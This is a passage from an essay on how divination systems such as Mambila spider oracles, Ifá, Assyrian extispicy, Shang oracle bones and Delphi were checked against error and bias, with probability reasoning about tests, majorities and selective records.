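A card on or near the stick meant the first answer, and a card on or near the stone meant the second. But the cards were pointed, and diviners generally held that a card lying on the stick and pointing at the stone meant the second answer. One diviner ignored the points and looked at whether a card had turned over. If one card went to the stick and the other to the stone, diviners usually treated the result as no answer. Diviners took cards dragged into the hole as a warning of a death. The signs on the cards hardly mattered, because diviners consulted them only when the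 animal had pushed a card into the stack.

These rules left the interpreter only a little room for judgment. Zeitlyn suspects that experienced diviners rarely rejected a pattern as meaningless, while beginners did so more often. An expert who knew more rules could get an answer from a pattern that a beginner would have thrown out, and his own expectations could influence which rule he used. According to *Anthropological Studies of Divination*, diviners also often ignored extra detail, such as a card pointing out of the pot, when the basic answer was the one the client preferred.

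### Test questions and second pots

Diviners put each question to the same pot twice, swapping the stick and the stone the second time. If the crab pushed the cards to the left both times, the two answers contradicted each other and the diviner rejected them. This guarded against a crab that favoured one direction, much as the Zande reversed test guarded against poison that was too strong.

About once a month the diviner put a special porridge into the burrows, urging the animals to tell the truth and be strong, or to lie and die. Two or three days later he tested each pot with a question such as "Am I here?" or "Will I eat maize porridge today?" He abandoned a pot if it kept getting these questions wrong and disagreeing with the other pots. Trainees practised reading the cards on the same sort of question.

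These known-answer tests would have been powerful if diviners had kept a tally, but Zeitlyn describes none. Suppose a diviner asks ten such questions and keeps any pot that gets at least eight right. A pot whose answers are random passes about 5% of the time, while one that is right nine times in ten passes about 93% of the time. With only a few questions, a random pot can easily pass by luck. If a diviner tests eight random pots with three questions each, he should expect one to get all three right.

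The test questions were also rather easy to pass. The right answer to "Am I here?" is always yes, and diviners normally assigned yes to the stick, so a crab that always pushed cards towards the stick's usual side would pass unless the diviner swapped the stick and the stone. A man who asks whether he will eat maize porridge can also make sure that he does. The diviner knew the right answer when he read the cards, so he could honestly read an unclear pattern as a correct one. A trainee who practised this way may have been learning to find the expected answer as much as to read the cards.

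The Mambila also checked answers by putting the same question to different spiders. This is a better check than asking one spider twice, since two spiders in separate burrows are unlikely to share the same habits, but the same people usually read both pots. The longest example in Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* is from January 1987, when a man named Wong consulted an elder named Bi about his daughter, who had malaria. They wanted to know whether witchcraft had caused the illness and whether a *sua*, a ritual oath against doing harm, would protect her. The session took six hours and 42 questions. These six came near the end.

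| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 33. Will the oath end the problem? | No (they read this answer only after asking question 37) |
| 34. Does she need the oath or some other treatment? | The oath |
| 35. Will the oath end the problem? | No |
| 36. Is the witch a man or a woman? | A woman |
| 37. Will the oath end it, or is there other witchcraft, such as something buried? | The oath will end it |
| 38. Is something buried, or will the oath end it? | The oath will end it |

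Wong's wife had long quarrelled with one of his female relatives over the use of a field. The diviners assumed that the answer to question 36 referred to this quarrel, without asking the spiders to confirm this. People often took oaths in land disputes, so the oath now seemed suitable again. After questions 37 and 38 the diviners settled on it and ignored the earlier answers.

Four of these questions asked directly whether the oath would be enough, and the answers were two noes followed by two yeses. Four coin tosses would also average two of each. Zeitlyn was told that diviners believed an answer only if several pots agreed, but he never saw this become an issue, because the diviners read most conflicts as extra detail. Requiring strict agreement would not have been a very demanding test, since three pots giving random answers would all agree one time in four.

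Zeitlyn rejects the cynical view that such a session is a game of Twenty Questions that continues until the players get the answer they want, because the diviners believed in what they were doing and reasoned with care. The contradiction made them consider buried witchcraft, which they had not thought of before. In *Divination and Ontologies* (2021), he adds that reformulating questions helps to keep futures open. This is a fair defence of the diviners' sincerity, and perhaps of the session as a way of thinking through a family's troubles. It doesn't make the final answer more reliable, because sincere people can also stop asking when the answers suit them.

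The sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed how easily this happens. In an experiment that Zeitlyn retells, American students discussed a personal problem with a counsellor over an intercom by asking him yes-or-no questions. They didn't know that he was reading his answers from a random sequence fixed in advance. A Jewish student asked whether to go on dating a non-Jewish woman despite his family's displeasure. When the answer was no, he supposed that an outsider might see things he had missed. A physics student was told not to change subject and, eight questions later, that he would not get a degree, at which point he asked whether the counsellor was still there. Students sometimes considered that the answers might be random, but they didn't test the idea. An interpreter can add little to a yes-or-no answer, but whoever chooses the next question still has a lot of influence over the consultation.

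### Diviners as witnesses

Loose reading did little harm when the result was an oath, but it could do much more when somebody went on trial. During Zeitlyn's fieldwork in the 1980s, witchcraft was a crime under Cameroon's Penal Code, and the Mambila treated a verdict as authoritative only if two respected diviners with no personal involvement had carried out the divination. The chief of Somié, who heard cases in the village, neither divined nor consulted *ŋgam dù*. Zeitlyn thinks this distance made the chief's judgments more acceptable, because people saw them as more neutral.

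The chief could send an accused witch to the town of Bankim, where the case entered the state system. At a trial in Banyo, the diviners who had "caught" the witch testified for the prosecution. Prison sentences ranged from six months to ten years. The authorities also held several people from Somié for more than a year before courts acquitted them. The practice seems to have lasted. Zeitlyn's much later article in The Conversation, *The fascinating Cameroonian art of spider divination is on display*, still describes divination results as usable evidence in the country's courts.

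The two-diviner rule made it harder for one man with a grudge to convict an enemy. It was a weaker check on honest error, because it required two people without a stake in the case, not two separate consultations. The diviners also belonged to the same group of senior men who discussed and decided village court cases, and women were not allowed to divine. The rule also did not address the bias of whoever brought the suspicion, since someone still had to decide which names to ask about. In Wong's case, the suspects came from a family quarrel.

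The acquittals suggest that the state courts did not treat a spider's answer as conclusive. That was a check on divination, but it came only after the accused had spent a year in custody.

### Public weight and room to interpret

The Banen, who live farther south in Cameroon, also used spiders but gave the diviner much more to do. Idelette Dugast, who worked among them from the mid-1930s to the late 1950s, recorded that a diviner asked a single question in the evening and read the result in the morning. Since he could not spend weeks on a chain of narrow questions, he asked a broad one, such as whether the client was all right, was threatened by enemies and would survive the year.

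The diviner laid four notched batons over the hole, placed eight stones around it to stand for different people, and used a set of 84 cards. The batons could end up in 24 orders, and each could land either side up, which makes 384 patterns, not counting how far they moved or where the cards lay. Dugast gives standard readings for only a few. In one, a baton "at the crossroads" meant that the client should avoid crossroads that day because the diviner had seen a corpse. A consultation usually led to a medicine or some other ritual treatment.

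The Banen did not use these results as evidence in court. People accused of witchcraft instead underwent an ordeal or swore an oath while holding a tortoise, which the Banen thought would kill a liar. Zeitlyn suggests that the contrast with the Mambila arises because an oracle whose results count in public disputes has to withstand accusations that the operator manipulated it, and so tends to have simple questions and strict rules. The Zande poison oracle, which gave yes-or-no answers and had royal authority, also fits this pattern.

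Other diviners help to enforce the rules. Zeitlyn explains in an interview that a diviner has to take care because his peers may dismiss his opinion if he gets the procedure wrong (Feuchtwang 2020, *David Zeitlyn on his book, Mambila Divination*). When he follows it correctly, people treat the result as something he reports and not as his own view. This can restrain a biased diviner, but it can also make people trust a random result more than a neighbour's guess.

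Zeitlyn doubts that use in court keeps Mambila divination so rule-bound, and says he is unsure what evidence would settle it. The method of divination could easily determine whether it is used in court instead. If the Banen happened to read their pots overnight, they needed broad questions, which produced vague answers and made the method a poor source of evidence. Banen elders also had authority as heads of lineages, so they had less need of an oracle to back their decisions.

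The Bamoun kingdom, which dominated the region in the late nineteenth century, banned politically dangerous divination. Clients could use the spider to find out about the chief's health, a state secret, so one law punished consulting it with death. Under another, a client who asked a diviner about an important man's illness was to die if the diviner said the man would live and he then died. Njoya, the kingdom's ruler, repealed both laws. Penalties for wrong predictions are unusual, and the second law punished the client rather than the diviner. It would have discouraged people from asking about the powerful without making diviners' answers any better.

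Ndembu divination, from what is now Zambia, is harder to reconcile with Zeitlyn's suggestion. Turner (1975), in *Revelation and Divination in Ndembu Ritual*, describes diviners who tossed 20 to 30 small objects in a winnowing basket and read the few that came out on top. A string of calabash pieces could stand for a family line, a marriage, a journey or a pot of beer, and the diviner chose the meaning that suited the case. Yet he might use this loose method to name a killer in front of the whole neighbourhood, and in the past a convicted sorcerer could be burned or driven out.

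A weaker form of the suggestion still holds, because a basket diviner's reading was not always final. Among the Ndembu, as among the Azande, a chief's poison oracle could overrule a diviner. Someone accused of sorcery could appeal to it, and if it cleared him, the diviner had to pay him half the fee but could keep the other half for his "hard work".

### Clients who hid the facts

Ndembu clients tested their basket diviners. They began by denying that they had come for a divination. Relatives of a dead person left an arrow beside the path, and the diviner had to find it. Sometimes they brought several arrows in a quiver, and he had to pick out the one that stood for the dead person's name. During the session he made statements about the death, and they were supposed to mislead him by answering falsely and pretending to agree. They also had to answer unanimously before he moved on.

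Turner never attended these public sessions. British law had driven divination about deaths into secrecy or across the border into Angola, so he relied on interviews, mainly with a former diviner named Muchona. His accounts may therefore describe how sessions were meant to go more than how they usually went.

Withholding facts stops a diviner from repeating what his clients have just told him. Picking one arrow out of five is a fair test too, since a guess succeeds only one time in five. But the diviner could watch his clients' faces, and Turner thinks an experienced diviner could spot discrepancies in their answers without much difficulty. To find a dead person's name, for example, he asked whether it belonged to the trees, the water or the animals, then whether the animal had hooves or pads, and so on. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one name from 1,024 if each halves the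 list.

Turner argues that finding the name impressed clients so much that they became less guarded and gave the diviner the information he needed. The test could therefore make them trust him too much. Finding an arrow and working out a name showed that a diviner was observant, but not that he could tell who had killed someone by sorcery, which nobody could have known.

The rule of unanimity also influenced the verdict. If the clients could not agree, the diviner might end the session, charge them two pieces of cloth and blame a witch among them for the confusion. Turner says the diviner also had to judge the balance of power between factions, since an unpopular verdict could put him in danger. An accused person with determined allies therefore had some protection, but one whom everyone already disliked had very little.

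Diviners did keep one kind of record. Clients brought a piece of firewood from the funeral camp, and the diviner kept it if they were satisfied with his verdict. An Angolan diviner told Turner that he had collected 25 pieces in 1951. The pieces recorded clients' satisfaction, which a diviner could earn by naming the person they already suspected.

The same diviner came to Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) in 1952, at the request of a man whose younger brother was wasting away, probably from tuberculosis. The diviner announced that the man who had sent for him was the sorcerer. The accused man asked the local chief to put the verdict to the poison oracle. The chief refused and told him to keep quiet or face the district commissioner, because divination into sorcery was illegal. The ban therefore kept him from appealing an accusation that the diviner had made despite it.

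Dissatisfied clients could also stay away. Zeitlyn told Feuchtwang that more Mambila than he expected said they had tried divination, disliked the answers and never gone back. Even some diviners had been reluctant to use divination in their own crises. In *Mambila Divination*, Zeitlyn uses life histories and more than 600 cases to study the clients' perspective, which he thinks anthropologists have neglected. If people leave because they dislike the answers, those who remain will tend to speak well of diviners, even if the answers are often wrong.

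### Ifá and the hidden question

In Ifá, a divination system of the Yoruba of Nigeria, the client may keep the question from the diviner by whispering it to a coin or a cowrie shell, as the American anthropologist William Bascom described in *Ifa Divination* (1969). The diviner then uses sixteen palm nuts, or a chain with eight half-shells, to arrive at a figure with eight positions, each marked in one of two ways, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible figures. If he uses the nuts, he records the result in dust on a carved tray. As *Divination tray* explains, the figure leads him to a particular set of verses. He recites those he has memorised, and the client picks the one that applies.

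A typical verse describes someone who consulted a diviner long ago, what sacrifice the diviner prescribed, whether the person made it and what happened next. The verses resemble legal precedents, but they don't show how often the advice worked, because nobody compiled them by following up every client.

This division of labour makes it hard for the diviner to tailor his advice. If he doesn't know whether a woman is asking about a pregnancy or a trading journey, he can't easily tell her what she hopes to hear, or slant the answer to favour her brother. The cast also limits which verses he can choose. He still has some room to tailor the advice, since he may know from gossip that she has no children, and he decides which of the figure's verses to recite first. Greek cities that sent sealed questions to Delphi were guarding against the same danger.

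It is less clear how often consultations followed this pattern. Zeitlyn complained in 1990 that scholars had recorded Ifá's verses and its mathematics but had hardly studied what diviners and clients actually did.

Even if everyone followed the procedure, the client's bias could strongly influence which verse he chose. Suppose the diviner recites eight verses and each has a one-in-four chance of seeming to fit the client's problem by coincidence. At least one will then seem to fit about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). If several fit, a man who already wants to make a journey can choose the most encouraging. He could guard against this by letting a friend who knows his question, but not the answer he hopes for, choose the verse.

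## Assyria and early China: separate diviners, majorities and records

An Ifá client who whispers her question to a coin is hiding it from a single diviner. The kings of Assyria employed dozens of diviners and other scholars, so they could also have them check one another. In the seventh century BCE these kings ruled much of the Near East from northern Iraq, and believed they did so on the gods' behalf. Scholars regularly sent them advice, which often directly affected policy. Radner, in *The Assyrian King and His Scholars*, puts the surviving letters and reports at about 1,300, all addressed to Esarhaddon, who reigned from 680 to 669, or to his son Ashurbanipal.

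### Reading a sheep's liver

Some signs, such as an eclipse or a deformed lamb, appeared without anyone asking for them. When the king had a question of his own, his diviners killed a sheep and examined its entrails, especially the liver. Kings had judged their plans by this procedure, called extispicy, for centuries, according to Maul (2015).

Wilhelmi's *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will in the Sargonid Period* explains how diviners got a yes or no answer from a liver. Their handbooks paired each feature with a prediction, but for a royal question they counted each feature only as favourable or unfavourable. In one report they found five unfavourable features and no favourable ones, so the answer was no. A few "joker" features could reverse the result or cancel it, so whoever decided that a mark was a joker had a lot of power over the answer. A scholar could also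 make an honest mistake by missing a feature he didn't know mattered.

Diviners often repeated the reading. *Who Will Appear Before the City?* reproduces a report from Ivan Starr's edition of the Assyrian queries to the sun god. The diviners described one sheep in detail, including the 16 coils of its colon, and labelled this the first extispicy (reading of entrails). They then described a second sheep, with 14 coils. Using a second sheep reduced the influence of one abnormal liver, but not of a diviner's own habits if the same man read both.

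The Assyrians also asked the god to disregard accidental flaws in the ritual, such as an unclean person touching the sheep. The Azande blamed broken taboos when an oracle failed, so the Assyrian formula should have removed a common excuse in advance.

### Diviners who could not confer

The most ambitious Assyrian check appears in a badly damaged text that modern scholars call the "Sin of Sargon". Sargon II, Esarhaddon's grandfather, moved into a new capital in 706 BCE. He had brought the gods into its temples on what his inscriptions call "an auspicious day" and prayed there for a long life. He died in battle the following year, probably in Anatolia, and his army did not bring back his body. According to Elayi's *Sargon II, King of Assyria*, he was the only king of the Assyrian empire to die in battle and go without a royal burial. Assyrians believed that the ghosts of the unburied haunted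 the living, and they took his death as a sign that the gods had abandoned him.

*The Early Iron Age Revival of State* (2018) reproduces the 1989 translation of the text by Hayim Tadmor, Benno Landsberger and Simo Parpola. In it, Sargon's son Sennacherib wants to learn what his father did wrong so that he can avoid repeating it. He divides his diviners into several groups (literally "three or four") so that they cannot approach or speak to one another. He then has them ask the gods Shamash and Adad whether Sargon died because he honoured Assyria's gods above Babylonia's and broke a divine treaty. All the groups say yes. After another extispicy, he decides to make new statues of Assur, Assyria's chief god, and Marduk, Babylon's. He advises his son to divide his diviners too, with one group performing the extispicy and another studying the features.

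This is a literary composition, not a record of a court proceeding. The tablet is so broken that the editors had to supply most of the words about the groups being unable to speak to one another. The sin is also uncertain, since Robson, in *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, summarises the charge against Sargon the other way round, as neglecting Assyria's gods in favour of Babylonia's.

Scholars also disagree about who wrote the text. In the 1989 edition, Sennacherib complains that Assyrian scribes stopped him from making Marduk's statue and so "shortened" his life. Because a living king would hardly write that, the editors concluded that the text dates from Esarhaddon's reign, in about 671 or 670. But the crucial words are damaged, and Elayi prefers the reading that the scribes "exhausted" his life. She thinks Sennacherib could have written this himself early in his reign, while he was still shocked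 by his father's death and before he destroyed Babylon in 689.

Robson calls the text propaganda from Esarhaddon's reign, and suspects that its author projected Esarhaddon's own dependence on diviners back onto his father. Weaver (2004) explains in *The "Sin of Sargon" and Esarhaddon's Reconception of Sennacherib* that Esarhaddon took a risk by abandoning his father's violent policy towards Babylon, and that many compositions from his reign justify the change. A story in which Sennacherib learns to honour Babylon's gods would have suited that purpose. Elayi's reading is possible, but the later date seems more likely.

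So we can't conclude that Sennacherib ever separated his diviners. But if the text is propaganda, its author must have expected readers to trust a verdict more when the diviners had no chance to agree on it beforehand. Wilhelmi thinks scholars working in the same area may indeed have compared their reports before sending them, to avoid a scandal or a reprimand.

The procedure in the story would have stopped diviners from copying each other, but their unanimity would still have been only modest evidence of anything beyond chance. Three yeses would come up by chance one time in eight, as with three throws of the Taiwanese divining blocks. The king could easily have caused the agreement himself. He asked every group the same leading question, and diviners who leaned towards the answer he seemed to expect would have agreed without talking to each other. Sennacherib could have tested for this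 by asking one group whether Sargon had died for honouring Babylonia's gods too much. If that group had also said yes, he would have known that his diviners were mostly agreeing with whatever he suggested.

### Rivals, foreigners and frightened men

A second opinion is most useful when the second expert doesn't know the first one's answer, uses a different method and can safely disagree. Sennacherib's groups of diviners were separate, but they all read livers and depended on him.

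Assyrian kings also had other methods. In 714 BCE Sargon attacked the northern city of Musasir, and a report on the campaign, written as a letter to the god Assur, describes the omens that came before the attack. Scholars took the planets' positions as a good sign and a lunar eclipse as foretelling the enemy's ruin, then confirmed this by reading livers. Robson calls this account the earliest surviving reference to scholarly omens deciding the course of an Assyrian campaign, and thinks the capture of the city convinced the court of its scholars' value.

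Favourable omens followed by a victory were weak evidence for divination, because Sargon had a strong army and won most of his campaigns. The scholars had also decided for themselves whose ruin the eclipse meant. If they wanted the campaign to go ahead, or knew that the king did, consulting a sheep as well as the moon would not have corrected for that bias.

By Esarhaddon's time the court also employed foreign experts. Radner describes a staff list from shortly after 671 BCE, when Esarhaddon conquered Egypt. It names 36 experts in the five main branches of Mesopotamian scholarship: seven astrologers, nine exorcists, five diviners, nine physicians and six performers of ritual laments. It then lists three "bird watchers", three Egyptian ritual experts, who may have interpreted dreams, and three Egyptian scribes. The bird watchers practised augury, which came from northern Syria and Anatolia.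 Like the liver diviners, they combined many separate observations into one favourable or unfavourable answer.

A bird's flight is unrelated to the shape of a sheep's liver, so the two methods could have been good for checking each other, provided that each had some predictive value and the experts worked separately. The list shows that both kinds of expert were at court, but not whether the king ever asked both the same question.

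Esarhaddon heard from experts who disagreed. When someone wrote to him that Venus was visible, the astrologer Nabu-ahhe-eriba told the king that this person was "a vile man, an ignoramus, a cheat". Another scholar, Balasi, who tutored the crown prince, wrote that the man could not tell Mercury from Venus. Archaeology's *Ancient Academia* quotes both letters. In another letter, which Wilhelmi cites, Balasi warned the king against a rival's interpretation: "This omen is a lie." Wilhelmi also mentions a report that two scholars had quarrelled in the palace.

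Rivals are good at finding mistakes because they gain from it, and places in the king's inner circle were lucrative and never secure. Some disputes were easy to settle, since anyone who knew the sky could look again on the next clear night. But these scholars argued about which planet was visible or which omen applied. They took it for granted that the planets carried messages about the king, so a rival could correct an observation of Venus and still leave a worthless prediction in place.

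Rivalry also gave people a reason to exaggerate or invent errors. The king could not master the whole literature, so he needed another expert to tell him which accusation to believe. Wilhelmi thinks the written reports probably went first to the chief astrologer, who assessed and condensed them. If so, one man could have removed a disagreement before the king heard of it.

Disagreeing with the king himself was more dangerous. Scholars swore loyalty to him, and he could dismiss them at any time. One complained that he had been put to work making bricks. Scholars posted far from the capital often had sons living at court, and Wilhelmi thinks the sons were in effect hostages. These measures, which may have discouraged treason, would also have discouraged scholars from giving the king unwelcome answers.

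The clearest example of fear distorting a reading comes from a conspiracy. Wilhelmi cites a letter in which a Babylonian scholar named Kudurru told Esarhaddon that officials had made him ask whether the chief eunuch would become king. Kudurru said he had faked a yes because he was afraid they would kill him. But he had just as strong a reason to call the reading a fraud when he wrote to Esarhaddon, since a sincere one would have looked like treason. Both times he gave the answer that was safest with the people he was addressing, so we can't tell what he really thought he saw.

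### Shang China: asking both ways and noting the outcome

Around 1200 BCE, some five centuries before Sargon, diviners at the Shang court in northern China asked questions in pairs. They hollowed out pits in turtle shells and the shoulder blades of cattle, applied heat until the bone cracked and read the cracks. Engravers then carved a record into the same piece. Archaeologists have recovered more than 100,000 inscribed pieces, most of them from the last Shang capital, near modern Anyang.

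A diviner put a statement to the bone, which historians call a "charge". Under King Wu Ding, diviners often paired a positive charge with a negative one. For example, they announced that Lady Hao, one of the king's wives, would have a good childbirth, and also that it would perhaps not be good. They might repeat both charges several times, sometimes on a set of five shells, and number the cracks.

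The paired charges resemble the Zande practice of reversing the question for the second fowl, and they might have exposed a diviner who saw a "yes" in every crack. But the Azande had a clear rule voiding contradictory results, whereas nobody knows how the Shang combined the readings of their cracks. The linguist Paul Serruys also noticed that when only one charge of a pair contains the word *qi*, roughly "perhaps", that charge usually describes the outcome the court did not want, so anyone who heard the pair could probably have told which answer the court preferred.

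The fullest inscriptions give the date, the diviner's name, the charge, a forecast and the outcome. The king read the cracks and made the forecast himself, so his diviners could not contradict him without claiming to read the cracks better than he did.

Wu Ding forecast that it would be good if Lady Hao gave birth on a *ding* day and very lucky if she did so on a *geng* day, two of the ten named days in the Shang week. She gave birth about a month later, on a *jiayin* day, and the engraver noted that it was not good, because the child was a girl. This didn't contradict the king, because he had made no forecast for that day.

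His forecast was unlikely to be proved wrong. If the birth was equally likely to fall on any of the ten days, there was a 20% chance that it would fall on one of the two he had named. Only a girl born on one of those days would have proved him wrong, so the chance of a visible failure was about 10%, even if he knew nothing about childbirth.

Other forecasts were safe because they were vague. Once, the diviner's charge was that the next ten days would bring no misfortune. The king read the cracks and said that there would be trouble and perhaps alarming news. On the fifth day a report arrived that enemies had attacked two settlements on the eastern border and raided fields in the west. The engraver recorded that alarming news had "really" come. This was more impressive than the forecast about Lady Hao, since the king had predicted something unwelcome and it happened soon. But the Shang had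 hostile neighbours on several sides, so some bad news within ten days was quite likely.

Only a small minority of the inscriptions mention an outcome, and those outcomes hardly ever contradict the king's forecast. The historian David Keightley, who studied the inscriptions for decades, argued that the grandest examples, in large, carefully cut characters, were meant to display that Wu Ding's forecasts came true. Engravers worked after the event, so they could choose which outcomes to carve. They recorded some bad news, including the disappointing birth and the raids, but the inscriptions seem to lack bad news that the king had failed to predict and disasters he predicted that never came.

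The notes may record few failures for reasons other than deliberate selection. A king who made vague or conditional forecasts would rarely have been plainly wrong, and an engraver might not have bothered to record an uneventful ten days. We can't tell these explanations apart without the forecasts whose outcomes nobody recorded. In any case, we can't use the notes to judge how accurate the forecasts were.

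By the end of the dynasty, around 1050 BCE, diviners had largely stopped asking both ways and instead used routine, hopeful charges, such as that the next ten days would bring no misfortune. The king usually pronounced the cracks auspicious.

### Two diviners out of three

The "Hongfan", or "Great Plan", a chapter of the Confucian classic the *Book of Documents*, gives an explicit rule for diviners who disagree. It is presented as advice from a Shang nobleman to King Wu of Zhou, who had just overthrown the Shang. Many modern scholars think it was written centuries later, so it is better evidence of what its author thought a king should do than of what any king did. In James Legge's translation (Chinese Text Project, *Great Plan*), the king appoints officers to divine with turtle shells and yarrow stalks. Three men interpret the result, and the king follows the two who agree.

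This rule keeps one eccentric or corrupt diviner from deciding the matter, or from blocking it. It also has officials read the signs instead of the king, although he still chooses the officials. A majority makes the answer more accurate only if the diviners are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes, and the chapter doesn't require them to work separately. According to an old commentary, traditionally ascribed to the scholar Kong Anguo, the rule means that the three men used different methods, inherited from three successive dynasties. If any of the methods had worked, this would have been a much better check than having three men read the same crack.

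People later applied the rule to ordinary advice. According to the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, officers from the state of Jin quoted it in 585 BCE to their commander, Luan Shu, who was facing troops from the rival state of Chu. Only three of his eleven advisers opposed a battle, so the officers said he should follow the rest and fight. Luan Shu replied that a commander should follow the majority when the advice on each side is equally good. He thought the three had given better advice, so he withdrew. His objection is sensible, because counting votes ignores what a leader knows about the quality of the arguments. But the same reasoning allows a leader who has already made up his mind to ignore any majority.

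The "Great Plan" also weighs divination against human opinion. On any great matter, the king should consult his own mind, his ministers and officers, the common people, the shell and the stalks. The chapter gives the result for six combinations of agreement and disagreement among these five.

| In favour | Opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five | None | "Great concord", with good fortune for the king and his descendants |
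| King, shell, stalks | Ministers, people | Fortunate |
| Ministers, shell, stalks | King, people | Fortunate |
| People, shell, stalks | King, ministers | Fortunate |
| King, shell | Stalks, ministers, people | Fortunate for internal matters, unlucky for external ones |
| King, ministers, people | Shell, stalks | Fortunate to keep still, unlucky to act |

Commentators took internal matters to include sacrifices and weddings, and external ones to mean military expeditions. So the king could hold a wedding when only the shell reading supported him, but he needed broader support to start a war. This is sensible, because a mistaken war does far more damage than a badly timed wedding.

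The chapter covers only six of the 32 possible combinations of five parties for or against a plan, but the weighting is fairly clear. When the shell and the stalks both favour a plan, the support of one human party is enough, so either the ministers or the people can prevail even if the king and the other group are opposed. When the shell and the stalks both oppose a plan, it should not go ahead even if every human party wants it.

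If the two methods were no better than chance, the rule was harmful. Suppose each independently came out favourable half the time, whatever the plan's merits. Together they would stop a quarter of the plans that the king, ministers and people all supported, and approve a quarter of those that only one party wanted. If both methods were accurate, the same weighting could be quite reasonable. The chapter has no instruction for the king to check whether they are accurate, or to give the shell less weight after it has been wrong.

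The rule may have helped people to disagree with the king. A minister who thought a campaign foolish could point to an unfavourable shell instead of openly opposing his ruler's judgment. This was useful even if the shell could not predict how the campaign would go. But the same chapter reserves rewards and punishments for the ruler, so a minister still depended on him for his career. He would have been wise to wait for the cracks before giving his opinion, and the king would then have heard the shell's answer repeated instead of an independent view.

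### The failures that Chinese writers left out

Later Chinese writers recorded many predictions with their outcomes, and Hong (2022), in *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies*, searched these records for failures. In the official dynastic histories, most predictions from dreams came true. But dreams are hard to verify because only the dreamer knows what happened in them. An emperor could say that his mother had dreamed of the sun or a dragon while she was pregnant with him, and the historian would record it as fact. People could also remember a suitable dream after the event.

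Predictions of a baby's sex make a better test, because a guess is right about half the time. If writers had recorded successes and failures alike, a useless method would have produced roughly equal numbers of each. Hong found many more successes than failures in dynastic histories, in encyclopedias and in local gazetteers, which describe a district's history and customs. The predictions also favoured boys over girls.

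Diviners using folk methods couldn't plausibly have told a baby's sex so reliably, so the most likely explanation is that people failed to report or write down the misses. If writers recorded every correct prediction but only one in ten of the wrong ones, a method no better than guessing would appear to be right about 91% of the time.

This makes selection in the Shang inscriptions more plausible too, but doesn't prove it, because the writers Hong studied worked in other genres and mostly many centuries later. Those writers could have left out failures without being dishonest, since a correct prediction about a future emperor makes a good story, while few people would bother to record that a village diviner had promised a boy and the baby was a girl. Hong suggests that reading about so many successes would have made people more confident in divination, and therefore more likely to overlook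 failures themselves.

Complete records would have helped only readers who knew how often a guess succeeds. During his fieldwork among the Yi, Hong asked people to rate a diviner who correctly predicted the sex of 50 babies out of 100. Most thought the diviner had at least some ability, and more than a quarter rated that ability high or very high. He also asked how many out of 100 someone with no ability would guess correctly. Fewer than 15% said 50, and most gave a much lower number.

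## Greek cities and Delphi: sealed questions and public debate

If a question's answer is almost impossible to guess, it can test an oracle without anyone working out how often guesses would succeed. In a Greek story, King Croesus of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, put such a question to several oracles. Delphi, a mountain sanctuary of the god Apollo in central Greece, won the test. Greek cities consulted Delphi for centuries about wars, new colonies and religious duties.

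A Greek city consulted Delphi by sending envoys with a question. In Athens the assembly, where any adult male citizen could speak and vote, chose the envoys and could decide the exact question. The envoys sacrificed at Delphi and put the question to the Pythia, the priestess who spoke for Apollo. They wrote down her reply and took it home, where the assembly or council decided what it meant and what to do about it.

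*Ancient Divination and Experience* (Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow, 2019) explains that most scholars think communities used oracles as unbiased authorities outside the city to settle internal quarrels. For example, Herodotus writes in *The Histories* (translated in 1920) that the Lydians nearly fought a civil war after Croesus's ancestor Gyges killed their king. Both sides agreed that Gyges would reign if Delphi approved, and it did. This works only if neither side can influence the oracle. Herodotus also writes that Cleomenes, one of Sparta's two kings, had an influential Delphian persuade the Pythia to declare the other king illegitimate.

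### Croesus's test

In the mid-sixth century BCE, Croesus was thinking of attacking Persia. He sent envoys to Delphi, several other Greek oracles and the oracle of Ammon in Libya. On the hundredth day after leaving, they were to ask what Croesus was doing at that moment and write down the answer. He decided what he would be doing only after they had gone. On the day, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The Pythia at Delphi replied in verse that she could smell tortoise and lamb cooking, with bronze beneath and bronze above. Croesus was also satisfied with the oracle of the hero Amphiaraus, though nobody recorded its answer.

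This known-answer test is much stricter than the ones Mambila diviners in Cameroon set for their spiders. The envoys didn't know the answer, so they couldn't give it away. The oracles had no time to copy one another, and their answers were written down, so nobody could improve them later. But the question was about the present, and Croesus wanted advice about a future war. An oracle that could tell what was being cooked far away might still be unable to predict who would win.

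King Croesus of Lydia sent lavish gifts to the oracles of Delphi and Amphiaraus, called them the only true oracles, and asked whether to attack Persia. Both replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, and advised him to ally with the strongest of the Greeks. He then asked Delphi whether his rule would last. The Pythia told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean never. He attacked, but Cyrus of Persia defeated him, and the empire that fell was his own. The "mule" was Cyrus, who ruled the Medes and had a Median mother and a Persian father of lower rank.

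Croesus's reading was reasonable, since there was little point in telling him to find allies if he was going to lose anyway. But the forecast would come true if either empire fell, so he learned very little from hearing it twice.

As a prisoner, Croesus sent his chains to Delphi and asked whether the god was ashamed. The Pythia replied that he was paying for Gyges's crime, that Apollo had delayed his fall by three years, and that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. These replies excuse the oracle after the fact, but the last is still good advice. When an answer has two readings that would lead to opposite decisions, the asker should go back with a narrower question.

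Croesus was a real king, and his offerings were still on display at Delphi when Herodotus was writing a century later. The test is probably a story. Herodotus names the Delphians as his source for an earlier tale about Croesus's father, and they would have had good reason to tell a story in which their oracle passed a test and its critic apologised. The classicist Joseph Fontenrose thought that no Greek or Lydian would have presumed to set such a test.

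In her chapter of the 2019 volume, Eidinow points out that Apollo never blames Croesus for the test, only for asking too few questions. Other scholars read the story as a warning against testing the gods. Greeks often put follow-up questions to the same oracle or consulted a second one, but some did find Croesus's test offensive. In the historian Xenophon's account, Croesus admits that gentlemen do not befriend people who distrust them. The asker's motive also mattered. When a Spartan named Glaucus asked whether he could swear a false oath and keep money that belonged to others, the Pythia told him that asking was as bad as doing it.

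Herodotus describes a simpler test in his account of Amasis, a king of Egypt who had been a thief in his youth. His accusers would take him to the nearest oracle, which sometimes convicted him and sometimes acquitted him. Once he was king, he neglected the gods who had acquitted him and honoured those who had convicted him. He could tell which verdicts were right because he knew he had committed the thefts, but an oracle that convicted everybody would also have passed his test. To detect such an oracle, he would have needed to ask about thefts he had not committed as well.

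### The wooden wall

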